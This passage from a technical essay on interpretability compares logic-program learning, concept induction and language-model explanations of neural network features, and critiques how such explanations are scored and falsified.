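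Without `unit` in the background knowledge, the facts about "ran 5 miles" and "ran 5 laps" are identical, since each phrase has three words and the second is a number. Every rule built from the other three predicates therefore covers both phrases or neither, so no search can find a complete and consistent hypothesis. Removing `next` instead also makes such a hypothesis impossible. "Pounds lost in round 9" contains a number, a unit and an ordinary word, as "ran 5 miles" does, so any rule that covers "ran 5 miles" also covers "pounds lost in round 9".

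A system that can refer to particular words can get around this by listing the units it has seen and accepting a number followed by "miles", "kg", "metres", "pounds" or "km". That hypothesis fits all ten phrases but misses "6 inches".

### Learning from failures

Even this small example has 760,098 possible rules, because four variables give 40 ways to fill in the four predicates, and a rule can combine up to five of these conditions. There are about 289 billion pairs of rules. Many of the rules are absurd, such as those in which a phrase comes after itself. If the user declares that P is a phrase and the other variables are words, 12,615 single rules remain. The problems in Cropper and Morel's first two experiments had about a million and about 10¹⁶ possible rules.

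Their system, Popper, reduces the search by learning from each hypothesis that fails. It repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** Propose a hypothesis that no earlier failure has excluded, starting with the smallest.
2. **Test.** Check which examples it covers.
3. **Constrain.** If it fails, exclude every other hypothesis that must fail for the same reason.

A hypothesis that covers a phrase on which the feature is silent is too general, and any more general hypothesis also fails because it covers that phrase too. A hypothesis that misses a phrase on which the feature fires is too specific, and any more specific hypothesis misses it too. Popper compares generality using the rules' conditions. Adding a condition makes a rule more specific, while removing a condition or adding an alternative rule makes a hypothesis more general.

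Take the rule that a phrase must contain a number that follows another word:

`fires(P) :- has(P,U), next(U,V), number(V).`

The rule misses "3 metres deep", where the number comes first. Popper can therefore exclude every hypothesis that only adds conditions to this rule, including the plausible one that also requires a unit after the number. The rule also wrongly covers "ran 5 laps", so Popper can exclude every hypothesis that keeps the rule and adds a second one to catch "3 metres deep". If a rule covers no firing phrase, Popper excludes larger hypotheses that contain it, provided their rules do not refer to one another.

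Cropper and Morel illustrate their system, Popper, with the task of finding a program that returns the last item in a list, given eight candidates. The first two programs tested fail, which rules out six candidates, and the third is correct. In their experiments on games, robot strategies and lists, the constraints learned from failed programs greatly reduced the search. Popper also guarantees that its answer is the smallest complete and consistent hypothesis.

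That guarantee is only as useful as the negative examples. If the five silent phrases were all ordinary text such as "the council met again", the rule "contains a number" would be complete and consistent, and Popper could return it. Popper can exclude that rule only if the negative examples include a phrase like "ran 5 laps". Similarly, EleutherAI's overly broad description "the word 'stop'" passes the usual tests because their negative examples don't rule it out.

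### Wrong labels

Popper assumes that every example is labeled correctly. Suppose someone records "ran 5 laps" as a firing phrase by mistake. The correct rule now misses a positive example, so Popper discards it along with every more specific rule. No other hypothesis works either, because any rule that covers "ran 5 laps" also covers "a 40 page book". Popper would search all the remaining hypotheses and return nothing. On other data, it might return a long hypothesis that fits the mistake.

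*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) presents a version that tolerates errors. It compares hypotheses instead of rejecting each one for a single mistake, and it weighs their accuracy against their size so that it does not add rules just to fit a few bad labels. Wahlig's experiments suggest that it handles noisy examples better than the original but takes longer, since each failure excludes fewer hypotheses.

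A simple way to weigh size against accuracy is to add up the conditions and the errors:

cost = literals in the hypothesis + false positives + false negatives

A literal is one term of a rule, such as `number(V)`, including the term before `:-`. Suppose there are 100 firing and 100 silent phrases like those above, with four wrong labels. The correct rule has five literals and makes four apparent errors, for a total of 9. "Contains a number" has only three literals but wrongly covers about 60 silent phrases, for a total of about 63. Adding a five-literal rule for each wrong label to the correct rule eliminates the errors but raises the total to 25. The correct rule therefore has by far the lowest total. On the original ten phrases, however, its total is 5, the same as for an empty hypothesis that never predicts a firing. With so few examples, the errors that a rule avoids barely offset its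 length.

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, replace this count with a cost in bits:

cost = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

The first term is the length of a message that states the hypothesis h, and the second is the length of a message that states the examples E to someone who knows h. In their worked example, 2 and 5 are positive examples, 3 is a negative example, and the hypothesis is "prime". Stating the hypothesis takes 12.1 bits and stating the examples takes 5.4, for a total of 17.5.

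Part of the second term penalises rules that cover too much. "Prime" covers four of the ten possible numbers, and picking the three examples out of those four takes 2 bits. With a rule that covered all ten, picking out the same three would take 6.9 bits. This penalty helps the method learn from unbalanced examples, or even from positive examples alone. The method outperformed the simple count when examples were few or, as is normal for features, unbalanced.

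### Logic learning on real networks

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, obtained background knowledge from inside a network. They trained three image classifiers to tell normal faces from faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth had swapped places. Each classifier was right on more than 99% of test images. The researchers then explained its decisions in four steps:

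1. **Find the parts.** They trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity to locate eyes, noses and mouths, using about 450 images per part with the correct areas marked.
2. **State the facts.** They took the centre of each detected part and computed which parts were above or to the left of which others.
3. **Choose examples.** They selected 100 images, 50 from each predicted class, on which the classifier was least certain.
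4. **Learn a rule.** They gave the facts to Aleph, an older ILP system that can handle some noise.

For the classifier VGG16, Aleph learned:

```
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).
```

One rule classifies an image as a face if it has a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. This rule agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% of 1,998 images. The figures for the other two networks were 99.05% and 99.75%.

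This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifiers were almost always right, so any rule that solves the task would almost always agree with them, even if the classifiers used some other cue. The rule leaves out the second eye, which works because the parts only swap places in these images, so if the nose and mouth are in position, both eyes must be too. The test does not show whether VGG16 would accept a face with one eye on its chin, as the rule would. The rule also describes the network's final decision, and its vocabulary came from three parts that the researchers chose in advance.

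#### Labels for hidden neurons

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) explains individual neurons using concept induction, a relative of ILP that looks for a class, or a combination of classes, that separates positive from negative examples. The background knowledge is a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, which should in principle allow more general labels than a fixed list of objects.

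They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied a layer of 64 neurons near its output. For each neuron, the positive examples were pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each picture. The system searched for the class expression with the highest accuracy (which the researchers call coverage) over both sets.

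Every active neuron's best label scored above 0.96. Dalal and colleagues then tested the labels on new pictures from Google Images. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found by searching for it activated the neuron, and only 20 labels passed. The label "plank and casserole" had scored 0.998, but fewer than 4% of the new pictures activated its neuron.

Scores this high are easy to get when positive examples are scarce, because a label that matches no picture is still correct for almost every picture. The search also chose from two million classes, so some were likely to fit by chance.

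The confirmation test also has problems. For a neuron labeled "crosswalk", the 2023 paper gives 8.72 as the activation it had to reach and reports that 91% of a second batch of crosswalk pictures reached it, but gives their average activation as 4.17. These figures cannot all be correct. The percentages probably count any activation above zero, which would make the test much easier to pass. The test also ignores how often a neuron fires on pictures of other things. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, fired on 96% of the pictures found with its label and on 85% of the rest.

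A year later, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on pictures and text to choose labels from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures and named what distinguished the two groups. The table counts labels that passed both the confirmation test and a statistical test of whether the neuron responded more strongly to its own pictures.

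| Method | Neurons with a validated label | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 12 |

The researchers conclude that concept induction did best, which is true if each repeated label is counted only once. GPT-4 explained the most neurons, although it saw fewer negative examples. Repeated labels are not necessarily a fault, since several neurons may respond to the same thing.

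Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on a different network and picture collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 had the label "snowy mountain", which is reasonable because the network was trained to recognise snowy mountains. But on average, the 32 neurons also fired on 53% of the pictures found with other labels, so the labels identify something that tends to excite each neuron but are poor rules for predicting when it fires.

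### Hypotheses in words and in code

ILP systems search a predefined space of rules. A language model can propose a rule directly, in English or in Python, and several experiments have compared the two forms.

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, gave GPT-4 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns each input into an output. The inputs were grids of coloured cells in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), single rows of cells in 1D-ARC, lists of numbers in List Functions, and short spreadsheet-like strings in SyGuS. GPT-4 either predicted the output for a new input directly, wrote programs, or wrote hypotheses in English and then turned them into programs. The researchers ran the programs on the known examples and kept one that fitted. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

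| Method | ARC | 1D-ARC | List Functions | SyGuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 17 | 39.6 | 31 | – |
| Programs only | 23 | 61.1 | 59 | 94.3 |
| English, then programs | 30 | 73.1 | 69 | 94.3 |

Writing the idea in English first helped on everything except SyGuS, where programs alone already solved nearly every task. On 1D-ARC it helped even though it had only 64 attempts, compared with 80 for the programs-only method. English seems to have made it easier to find ideas, which could then be checked by running them as code.

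English hypotheses were much less useful without code. GPT-4 solved 19% of the ARC puzzles when it applied hypotheses written by people directly, and 45% when it turned such hypotheses into programs. Part of that gain came from making several attempts and checking each against the examples, which the English version did not allow. But checking was a reliable way to choose a program, because one that fitted the known examples almost always gave the right answer on the new one.

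GPT-4 often failed to turn a correct English hypothesis into a working program. It found a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles, but only 33 of those led to a working program. One hypothesis written by a person referred to a "color pattern" on the left of the grid. GPT-4 treated this as the first three columns and wrote the wrong program. Its own hypothesis mentioned a 3 × 3 coloured square instead and led to a correct program.

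*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of applying rules that GPT-4 had proposed. GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time and revised the best one for up to three rounds. In one version, GPT-4 also applied the rules. In the other, GPT-4 translated any English rules into Python, and a computer program applied them. The tasks were ACRE (working out which objects set off a machine), MiniSCAN (translating a tiny invented language), List Functions, and MiniARC, which has 5 × 5 grids. Each table cell gives the percentage of individual answers that were right, then the percentage of tasks with every answer right.

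| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 64.0 / 28.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 13.8 |
| Rules applied by GPT-4 | 70.0 / 32.0 | 46.3 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 52.0 | 15.1 / 9.2 |
| Rules applied by a program | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |

Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could work out the grammar in MiniSCAN but could not follow it. The share of tasks fully solved fell from over 80% when a program applied the rules to almost zero when GPT-4 applied the same rules itself.

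Direct prediction was best on individual MiniARC answers, but it solved about as many whole tasks as the programs did. It gets some answers right on tasks where it has no rule that works for every example. A language model shown a feature's firings might likewise predict new ones fairly well without anyone learning what the feature detects.

The evaluator model in the explain-and-score pipeline has the same job that GPT-4 did badly here, so a low score may reflect poor application of a description rather than a poor description. But MiniSCAN's rules have to be applied repeatedly and in the right order, while most feature descriptions only require a judgement such as whether a word is a unit of weight. Both studies also used GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Current models follow instructions far more reliably, so the gaps are probably much smaller now.

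More recent work keeps both forms together. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, model how people learn rules from a sequence of examples. Each of their hypotheses is an English description paired with a Python program. A hypothesis gains probability if its description is short and its program matches the examples:

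P(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × … × P(e_T | h)

A language model proposes new hypotheses as examples arrive, and the formula decides how much weight each one gets. With five proposals at a time, this method was better at predicting which of 250 list puzzles people would find hard than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs for each example. This is evidence about how people learn, but it doesn't show that the pairs are more accurate than either form alone.

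The researchers dropped the code for one task, in which a shopping assistant asks questions to find the right product. It is hard to express in Python whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's answer, so a language model judged the fit directly. They argue that neither language nor code alone is enough for everything people can learn, but that one may be enough in a given domain.

### What carries over to features

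The most useful lesson is probably how to choose examples, since researchers can test a feature on any text. Piriyakulkij and colleagues choose each new experiment by its expected information gain, or how much the result should change the probabilities of the competing hypotheses. Suppose two explanations of the invented feature are equally likely: "a number followed by a unit of length or weight" and "a number followed by any unit". Testing "3 hours" gives one bit of information because the result eliminates one explanation, while testing "6 inches" gives none because both predict that the feature will fire.

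If an exhaustive ILP search finds no rule, no rule of the permitted size fits the examples in that vocabulary. If the same facts describe two texts that activate the feature differently, the vocabulary lacks a predicate that distinguishes them. By contrast, a language model that fails to write a good description may have overlooked one.

Activations fit less well into this framework because ILP needs each example to be either positive or negative. Dalal and colleagues therefore discarded every picture whose activation was between 20% and 80% of the neuron's maximum. The rule is then learned without examples from the middle of the range, where the feature may respond to something else. Setting the threshold at zero would keep all the data but treat the weakest activations like the strongest, even for a feature like the Arabic one, whose weakest activations are mostly on other text.

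An ILP system would treat those firings as noise, but they are not labelling mistakes, because the network gives essentially the same activation every time it reads the same text. Collecting more examples would average out random mistakes, but it would turn up more of these exceptions, which may follow a rule that the available predicates cannot express.

The vocabulary of predicates is the hardest part to transfer. In the ten-phrase example, `unit` was given, which made the rule easy to find. For a real feature, nobody knows in advance which predicates matter. Rabold and colleagues suggest starting with a much larger set of concepts, since ILP is good at ignoring irrelevant ones. But Cropper and colleagues note that too much irrelevant background knowledge harms learning. Adding 20 more predicates about single words to the ten-phrase example would raise the number of sensible rules from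 12,615 to about 23 million.

Some ILP systems can invent predicates. Metagol, for example, learns a program that drops the first four items of a list by inventing a helper that drops two and using it twice. Predicate invention remains difficult, and many systems need the user to specify much of a new predicate's form. It also only combines predicates the system already has, so a system with only `has`, `next` and `number` cannot invent a predicate that separates "miles" from "laps".

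A language model could supply the missing predicate, since it can distinguish a mile, which is a unit of length, from a lap, which usually isn't. An ILP system could then search for the best combination of the proposed predicates. Applying the resulting rule would still require deciding whether each new word is a `unit`, and using a language model for this would bring back some of the ambiguity of prose. For example, "stone" is a unit of weight in "lost 2 stone" but not in "threw 2 stone blocks".

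## Which kind of explanation can be shown to be wrong?

To show that an explanation is wrong, a researcher needs an input on which the explanation makes a definite prediction and the feature does something else. That requires a fixed denotation. Huang and colleagues write the claim behind a label as an equivalence. For every input q in a test set Q,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q, E is the explanation and ⟦E⟧ is its denotation. The claim can fail in two ways. The neuron may stay silent on a string inside the denotation, which is a false positive for the explanation, or it may fire on a string outside the denotation, which is a false negative.

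In their example, "years between 2000 and 2003", the prediction for 2000 and 2003 depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints. Suppose that Q contains the years from 1999 to 2004, and consider two invented neurons:

| Neuron fires on | Score if endpoints count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, 2001, 2002, 2003 | Precision 1, recall 1 | Precision 1, recall 0.5 |
| 2001, 2002 | Precision 0.5, recall 1 | Precision 1, recall 1 |

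An evaluator can report a perfect score for either neuron by choosing how to interpret the description after seeing when the neuron fires. Choosing the interpretation beforehand would force the evaluator to accept that the description is wrong for one of them.

The regular expression `200[0-3]` removes the choice because it matches both 2000 and 2003, so it is wrong for the second neuron. It also settles cases that its author may never have considered. It matches the last four digits of "12000", but it finds nothing in "the year after 1999", which refers to 2000. Huang and colleagues count such indirect phrases as part of the English description's meaning.

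A researcher can also specify exactly what a prose explanation covers by writing down a convention such as "endpoints included, digits only" before the test. But this step is optional for prose, whereas a program can't run until its author has settled every such question.

### An audit of 300 descriptions

Huang and colleagues applied their definition to the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL in the work of Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which are the best 0.6% of the whole collection. For each one they built two sets of sentences:

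- **To find false positives,** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence.
- **To find false negatives,** the researchers searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description.

In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were judged valid. Most mistakes concerned spelling, which was checked with regular expressions instead, so even this audit of prose relied partly on code.

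The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the descriptions clearly contain information about their own neurons. But about a third of the firings they predicted did not happen, and they missed half of the firings that did. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" fired on violet but not on magenta.

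The audit is strict about weak activations but lenient about ambiguous sentences. It counts any activation above zero as a firing, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 covers most of a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the missed firings may therefore be weak ones that the descriptions were never meant to cover. Huang and colleagues also removed sentences before scoring if the description's wording left room for disagreement, so the F1 of 0.56 leaves out any errors the descriptions might have made on them.

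The simulation score did not predict which descriptions would do well, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weak. Even so, a researcher cannot use the score to pick out the reliable descriptions among those that score highest.

#### How a wrong description gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the predicted years are wrong, so the precision is 0.5. The five test fragments with strong activations all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random fragments contains "2001". If a share p of all fragments contain it, the probability that at least one of the five does is

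1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one fragment in 1,000, the description has about a 0.5% chance of losing its perfect score. A researcher would need about 3,000 random fragments for a 95% chance of finding "2001" at least once, but could write a sentence containing it in a few seconds.

The regular expression `200[01]` is wrong in the same way as the description, and a test on the same ten fragments would miss the error just as often. Because a program has a fixed meaning, it is easy to generate a string that tests it, but someone still has to do so.

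#### Interventions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. They chose four concepts that account for 27% of all the descriptions (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) and tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked the neurons, swapped in the values that the top few per cent had on a different input, and measured how often the output changed to match that input. They compared three rankings:

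- by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked the neuron to the concept
- by how well the neuron's activations separated tokens that express the concept from other tokens in the test inputs
- at random

On every task except numbers, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen by their measured activations had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. No single neuron changed the output as predicted on any task.

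Much of this failure comes from the neurons rather than the prose. If the network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will do little, whether its label is a sentence or a regular expression. But the activation ranking used the same neurons and did much better, so the failure is also partly due to the descriptions. The ranking did have the advantage of using the test inputs. A researcher who wanted to edit how the model handles locations would do better to measure activations on a list of place names than to search the labels for "location".

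Later work on SAE features has found clearer effects, but for a narrower kind of claim. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate from a model's weights which tokens each feature should make more likely. For one feature, these are "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features in a layer, on average, have a coherent group of tokens like this. When Liu and Deng set such a feature to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score of its top token changed more than it did for a comparison feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and the typical change was many times larger.

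These predictions name exact tokens, so a failed one would be easy to recognise. They were also more likely to succeed because the researchers chose features whose directions line up with particular output tokens, and removing such a direction lowers the scores of those tokens unless later layers compensate. The experiment shows that later layers usually don't, but it doesn't test any claim about the inputs that make the feature fire.

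Without an intervention, even a well-tested description may name something the network never learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines with randomly set parts scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. A language model can evidently describe a partly random feature well enough to predict when it fires. Even if that description is accurate, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced a detector for the property it names.

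### The case for a formal language

Huang and colleagues conclude that prose is a poor medium for explanations that people will base technical decisions on. They acknowledge that it is expressive and that nobody has to learn a notation to read it. But words are flexible because they are vague, and people normally resolve the vagueness by asking each other what they meant, which a reader of a stored label cannot do.

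They give several labels from the collection that they could not interpret with confidence. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The first half is right and the second half wrong if the neuron also fires on question marks, and the reverse is true if it fires only on periods. Naming a general category and then a narrower one leaves unclear whether the rest of the general category counts. Another label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to".

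In code, an author has to choose between `[.?!]`, which matches periods, question marks and exclamation marks, and `\.`, which matches only periods. Either might be wrong. For example, `\.` also matches the decimal point in "3.5", so a researcher who finds that the neuron ignores decimal points has shown that the pattern is wrong. The same finding might not show that the English label is wrong, because people could disagree about what "specifically" means.

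Restricting prose to a small set of words and constructions with agreed meanings could make it more precise, but Huang and colleagues argue that readers would then need training to understand the explanations, which gives up the main advantage of English. If training is necessary anyway, they argue, it may be better to use a language whose meaning is already exact, such as a programming language. However, fewer people can read explanations in a formal language. Huang and colleagues also favour formal explanations of groups of neurons over explanations of single ones.

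The argument for programs is strong for labels about form, such as punctuation and spelling, where an exact program exists. It is weaker for a label such as "pizza and related food items", because a program for it needs either a list of foods, which will omit some, or a trained classifier, whose boundary nobody can state exactly. The program will still give a definite answer for "mozzarella", which a test can contradict, but that answer may reflect the choices of whoever compiled the list rather than any hypothesis about the neuron.

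### Known functions in FIND

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron, so *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) uses over 2,000 functions whose rules are known. A language model sends inputs to a function, sees the outputs but not the rule, and then explains what the function does. For the 1,000 functions on strings, the model writes both an English description and Python code.

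The code and the English descriptions are tested differently. The researchers run the code on ten strings, and its output has to match the hidden function's output exactly. An evaluator model reads the English description and three input-output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that fits the description. The evaluator answers ten such questions for each description.

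| Explainer | Python, exact match | English, one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

Part of the gap between English and Python in the last row comes from guessing, which scores about 0.33 on the English test and almost nothing on the Python test. If the evaluator recognised the right pair for a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.82, which gives k = 0.73. That is still three times the score for code, but the rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in what counts as a correct answer, so the row doesn't show that English suits these functions better than Python.

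One FIND function replaces "a" with "b" and then puts the word in capitals. Suppose that an explainer finds both steps but reverses their order:

```python
s.replace("a", "b").upper()    # hidden function: "apple" -> "BPPLE"
s.upper().replace("a", "b")    # explainer's code: "apple" -> "APPLE"
```

The explainer's code fails on "apple" because it capitalises the word before looking for a lowercase "a". The English version, "changes a to b and capitalises the word", doesn't specify the order. An evaluator choosing among "BPPLE", "elppa" and "appld" will easily pick the first. Both explanations reflect the same understanding of the function, but the English passes because it omits the order, which the code gets wrong, and no question depends on it.

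A fair comparison would put both forms through the same test. An evaluator could write out the exact output that the English implies, or pick whichever of the three outputs is closest to the code's. In this example the code would pass the second test, since "APPLE" differs from "BPPLE" by one letter. Schwettmann and colleagues ran neither comparison, and they describe the English test as more forgiving of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. Tey and Jiang later tested models on hidden programs too, but scored only code, so their results don't compare the two forms either.

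The multiple-choice test is also weak at catching missed exceptions. Some FIND functions return a country's capital unless the country is in, for example, South America, where they return "undefined". GPT-4 almost never discovered the exception. Yet its descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of functions without exceptions, because only two of the ten questions concern the exception and the other eight can be answered from a description that omits it. A test meant to catch missed exceptions would need more questions about them, whether the explanations were prose or programs.

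Asking a language model to compare two descriptions directly is even weaker. GPT-4 classified "road transportation" and "transportation" as descriptions of the same function, although only the second covers aeroplanes.

An explainer can reason carelessly even when it writes code. On one numeric function, GPT-4 measured 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6, then wrote a program that returns 0.7 for every x above zero. Running the program on the measurements GPT-4 had collected would have exposed the error. Its English description contained the same numbers and was just as easy to refute. A sentence that gives exact values can be shown to be wrong just as a program can, though someone has to do the arithmetic.

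All these scores come from 2023 models. Current models would surely score higher, but that wouldn't fix the comparison, because the problem is in the tests.

### Testing and revising prose

The strongest reply to Huang and colleagues is that researchers can refute prose explanations without turning them into code, as long as they test them on the right inputs. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) tests SAE features that seem to detect reasoning because they fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. A language model wrote counterexamples, both text without reasoning that made the features fire and rewordings of reasoning that did not. These refuted all the "reasoning" labels. The paper suggests that such features respond to words that often accompany reasoning. Although "reasoning" is a vague label, people can tell without an exact definition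 that a few stock phrases in an unrelated text are not reasoning.

The inputs that refute a label are usually similar to the ones that seem to confirm it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for sentences that resemble a feature's activating examples but do not activate it. For EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't", one such sentence would be "we waited at the bus stop". They report that these hard negatives expose biases in existing methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad. They also split each explanation into components and revise it step by step, keeping several alternatives in a tree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead takes its hard negatives from passages where the feature being explained does not fire but one with a similar direction does.

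#### SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, turned testing and revision into an automatic loop. GPT-5 plays all the roles:

1. **Propose.** It reads ten texts with strong activations and writes several competing explanations.
2. **Test.** For each explanation it writes a new text that should activate the feature.
3. **Measure.** The system runs the text through the network and records the activation.
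4. **Decide.** GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
5. **Combine.** When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, it merges the accepted ones into a final description.

Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Qwen3-4b "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The loop tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature responded to neither. The final description limits it to "can't". Another feature fires on code for locking shared data. It did not respond when the loop tested "He turned the lock on the door", and its final description excludes ordinary locks.

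Han and colleagues compared the results with Neuronpedia's labels on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score from Bills and colleagues' pipeline. The table gives averages over the four layers, with Neuronpedia first.

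| Model | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.74 |

The large gains are in generative accuracy, which is almost exactly the test the loop uses. A description that is too narrow can still pass this test. If a feature fired on every negative contraction, the description "the word 'can't'" would score 1, because every text written from it would contain "can't". Predictive accuracy, which also penalises missed firings, improved much less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4b not at all. The loop seems to be better at removing false claims than at finding omissions.

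#### InterpAgent

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a loop that revises explanations using a more balanced test. For every explanation, the system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, finds where the best one is weakest, and proposes a revision. In one case, it started with "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" and found that texts had to be in informal French to activate the feature.

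In the reported results, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the system makes up to four revisions, and any of them can beat the single original. If all five explanations were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The French example shows that revision can help a great deal, but the win rates don't show that it usually does. Comparing only the original and the final revision, on new texts, would test this.

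#### SAEExplainer

SAGE revises one label at a time, while *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses failed tests to train the explainer itself. The researchers insert a feature's direction into the explainer's internal activity, and the explainer writes a description without seeing any examples of firings. They first train it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Then, for each new feature, the explainer writes several candidate descriptions, another model writes texts that fit each one, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They train the explainer to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature strongly over those that only sound plausible. They run two rounds of this process.

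They tested it on two layers in each of three models. The trained explainer's generative accuracy ranged from 27% to 58%, compared with 16–38% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 19–56% for the better of its GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels. The trained explainer scored highest on all six layers. One label improved from "references to naval ships and their specifications", which never activated its feature, to a description of shipbuilding and commissioning in the Royal Navy, which always did.

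The reward is the highest activation that any of the texts produces, so a description can score as well when one of its five texts activates the feature as when all five do. The explainer is also never rewarded for naming texts that don't activate the feature, so it has little reason to remove unnecessary detail. For one feature, it wrote that the trigger is film titles containing the word "Hates". A list of such titles activated the feature strongly, while the text written from Neuronpedia's GPT-5 label, which mentioned only verbs ending in "-s", had no effect. This refutes the label but doesn't show that the film titles matter. "She hates Mondays" would have been a better test of that, because it uses the word outside a film title.

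#### One description for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that many different features can receive the same description. If two features fire on different texts, a shared description with one fixed denotation cannot match both exactly, so it must be wrong about at least one. Researchers can find such errors by looking for duplicate labels and comparing the features behind them. A related measure, based on features with distant directions but similar descriptions, gave collision rates of 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Duplicates among semantic regexes or programs would expose errors in the same way.

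Even a loop that works well starts from labels that often need repair. A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, reports that 38% of the standard prose explanations failed a manual check of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma-2. Some were too broad, too narrow or false. Others described the input when the feature was about predicting the output. A few were correct but unreadable, which no test of predictions would detect.

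### Patching until nothing is left

A program can avoid refutation too, because its author can patch it after every failure. The "p.m." function from the start of this account wrongly matched "Ward 7 p.m. staff have a new rota". An explainer could add a condition:

`and "ward" not in text.lower()`

Patching the program removes that error, but the next one might involve a bus number, and the one after that a chapter. After enough patches, the program is a list of sentences with the right answer for each, so it explains nothing about the feature even though it makes no mistakes on the texts its author has seen.

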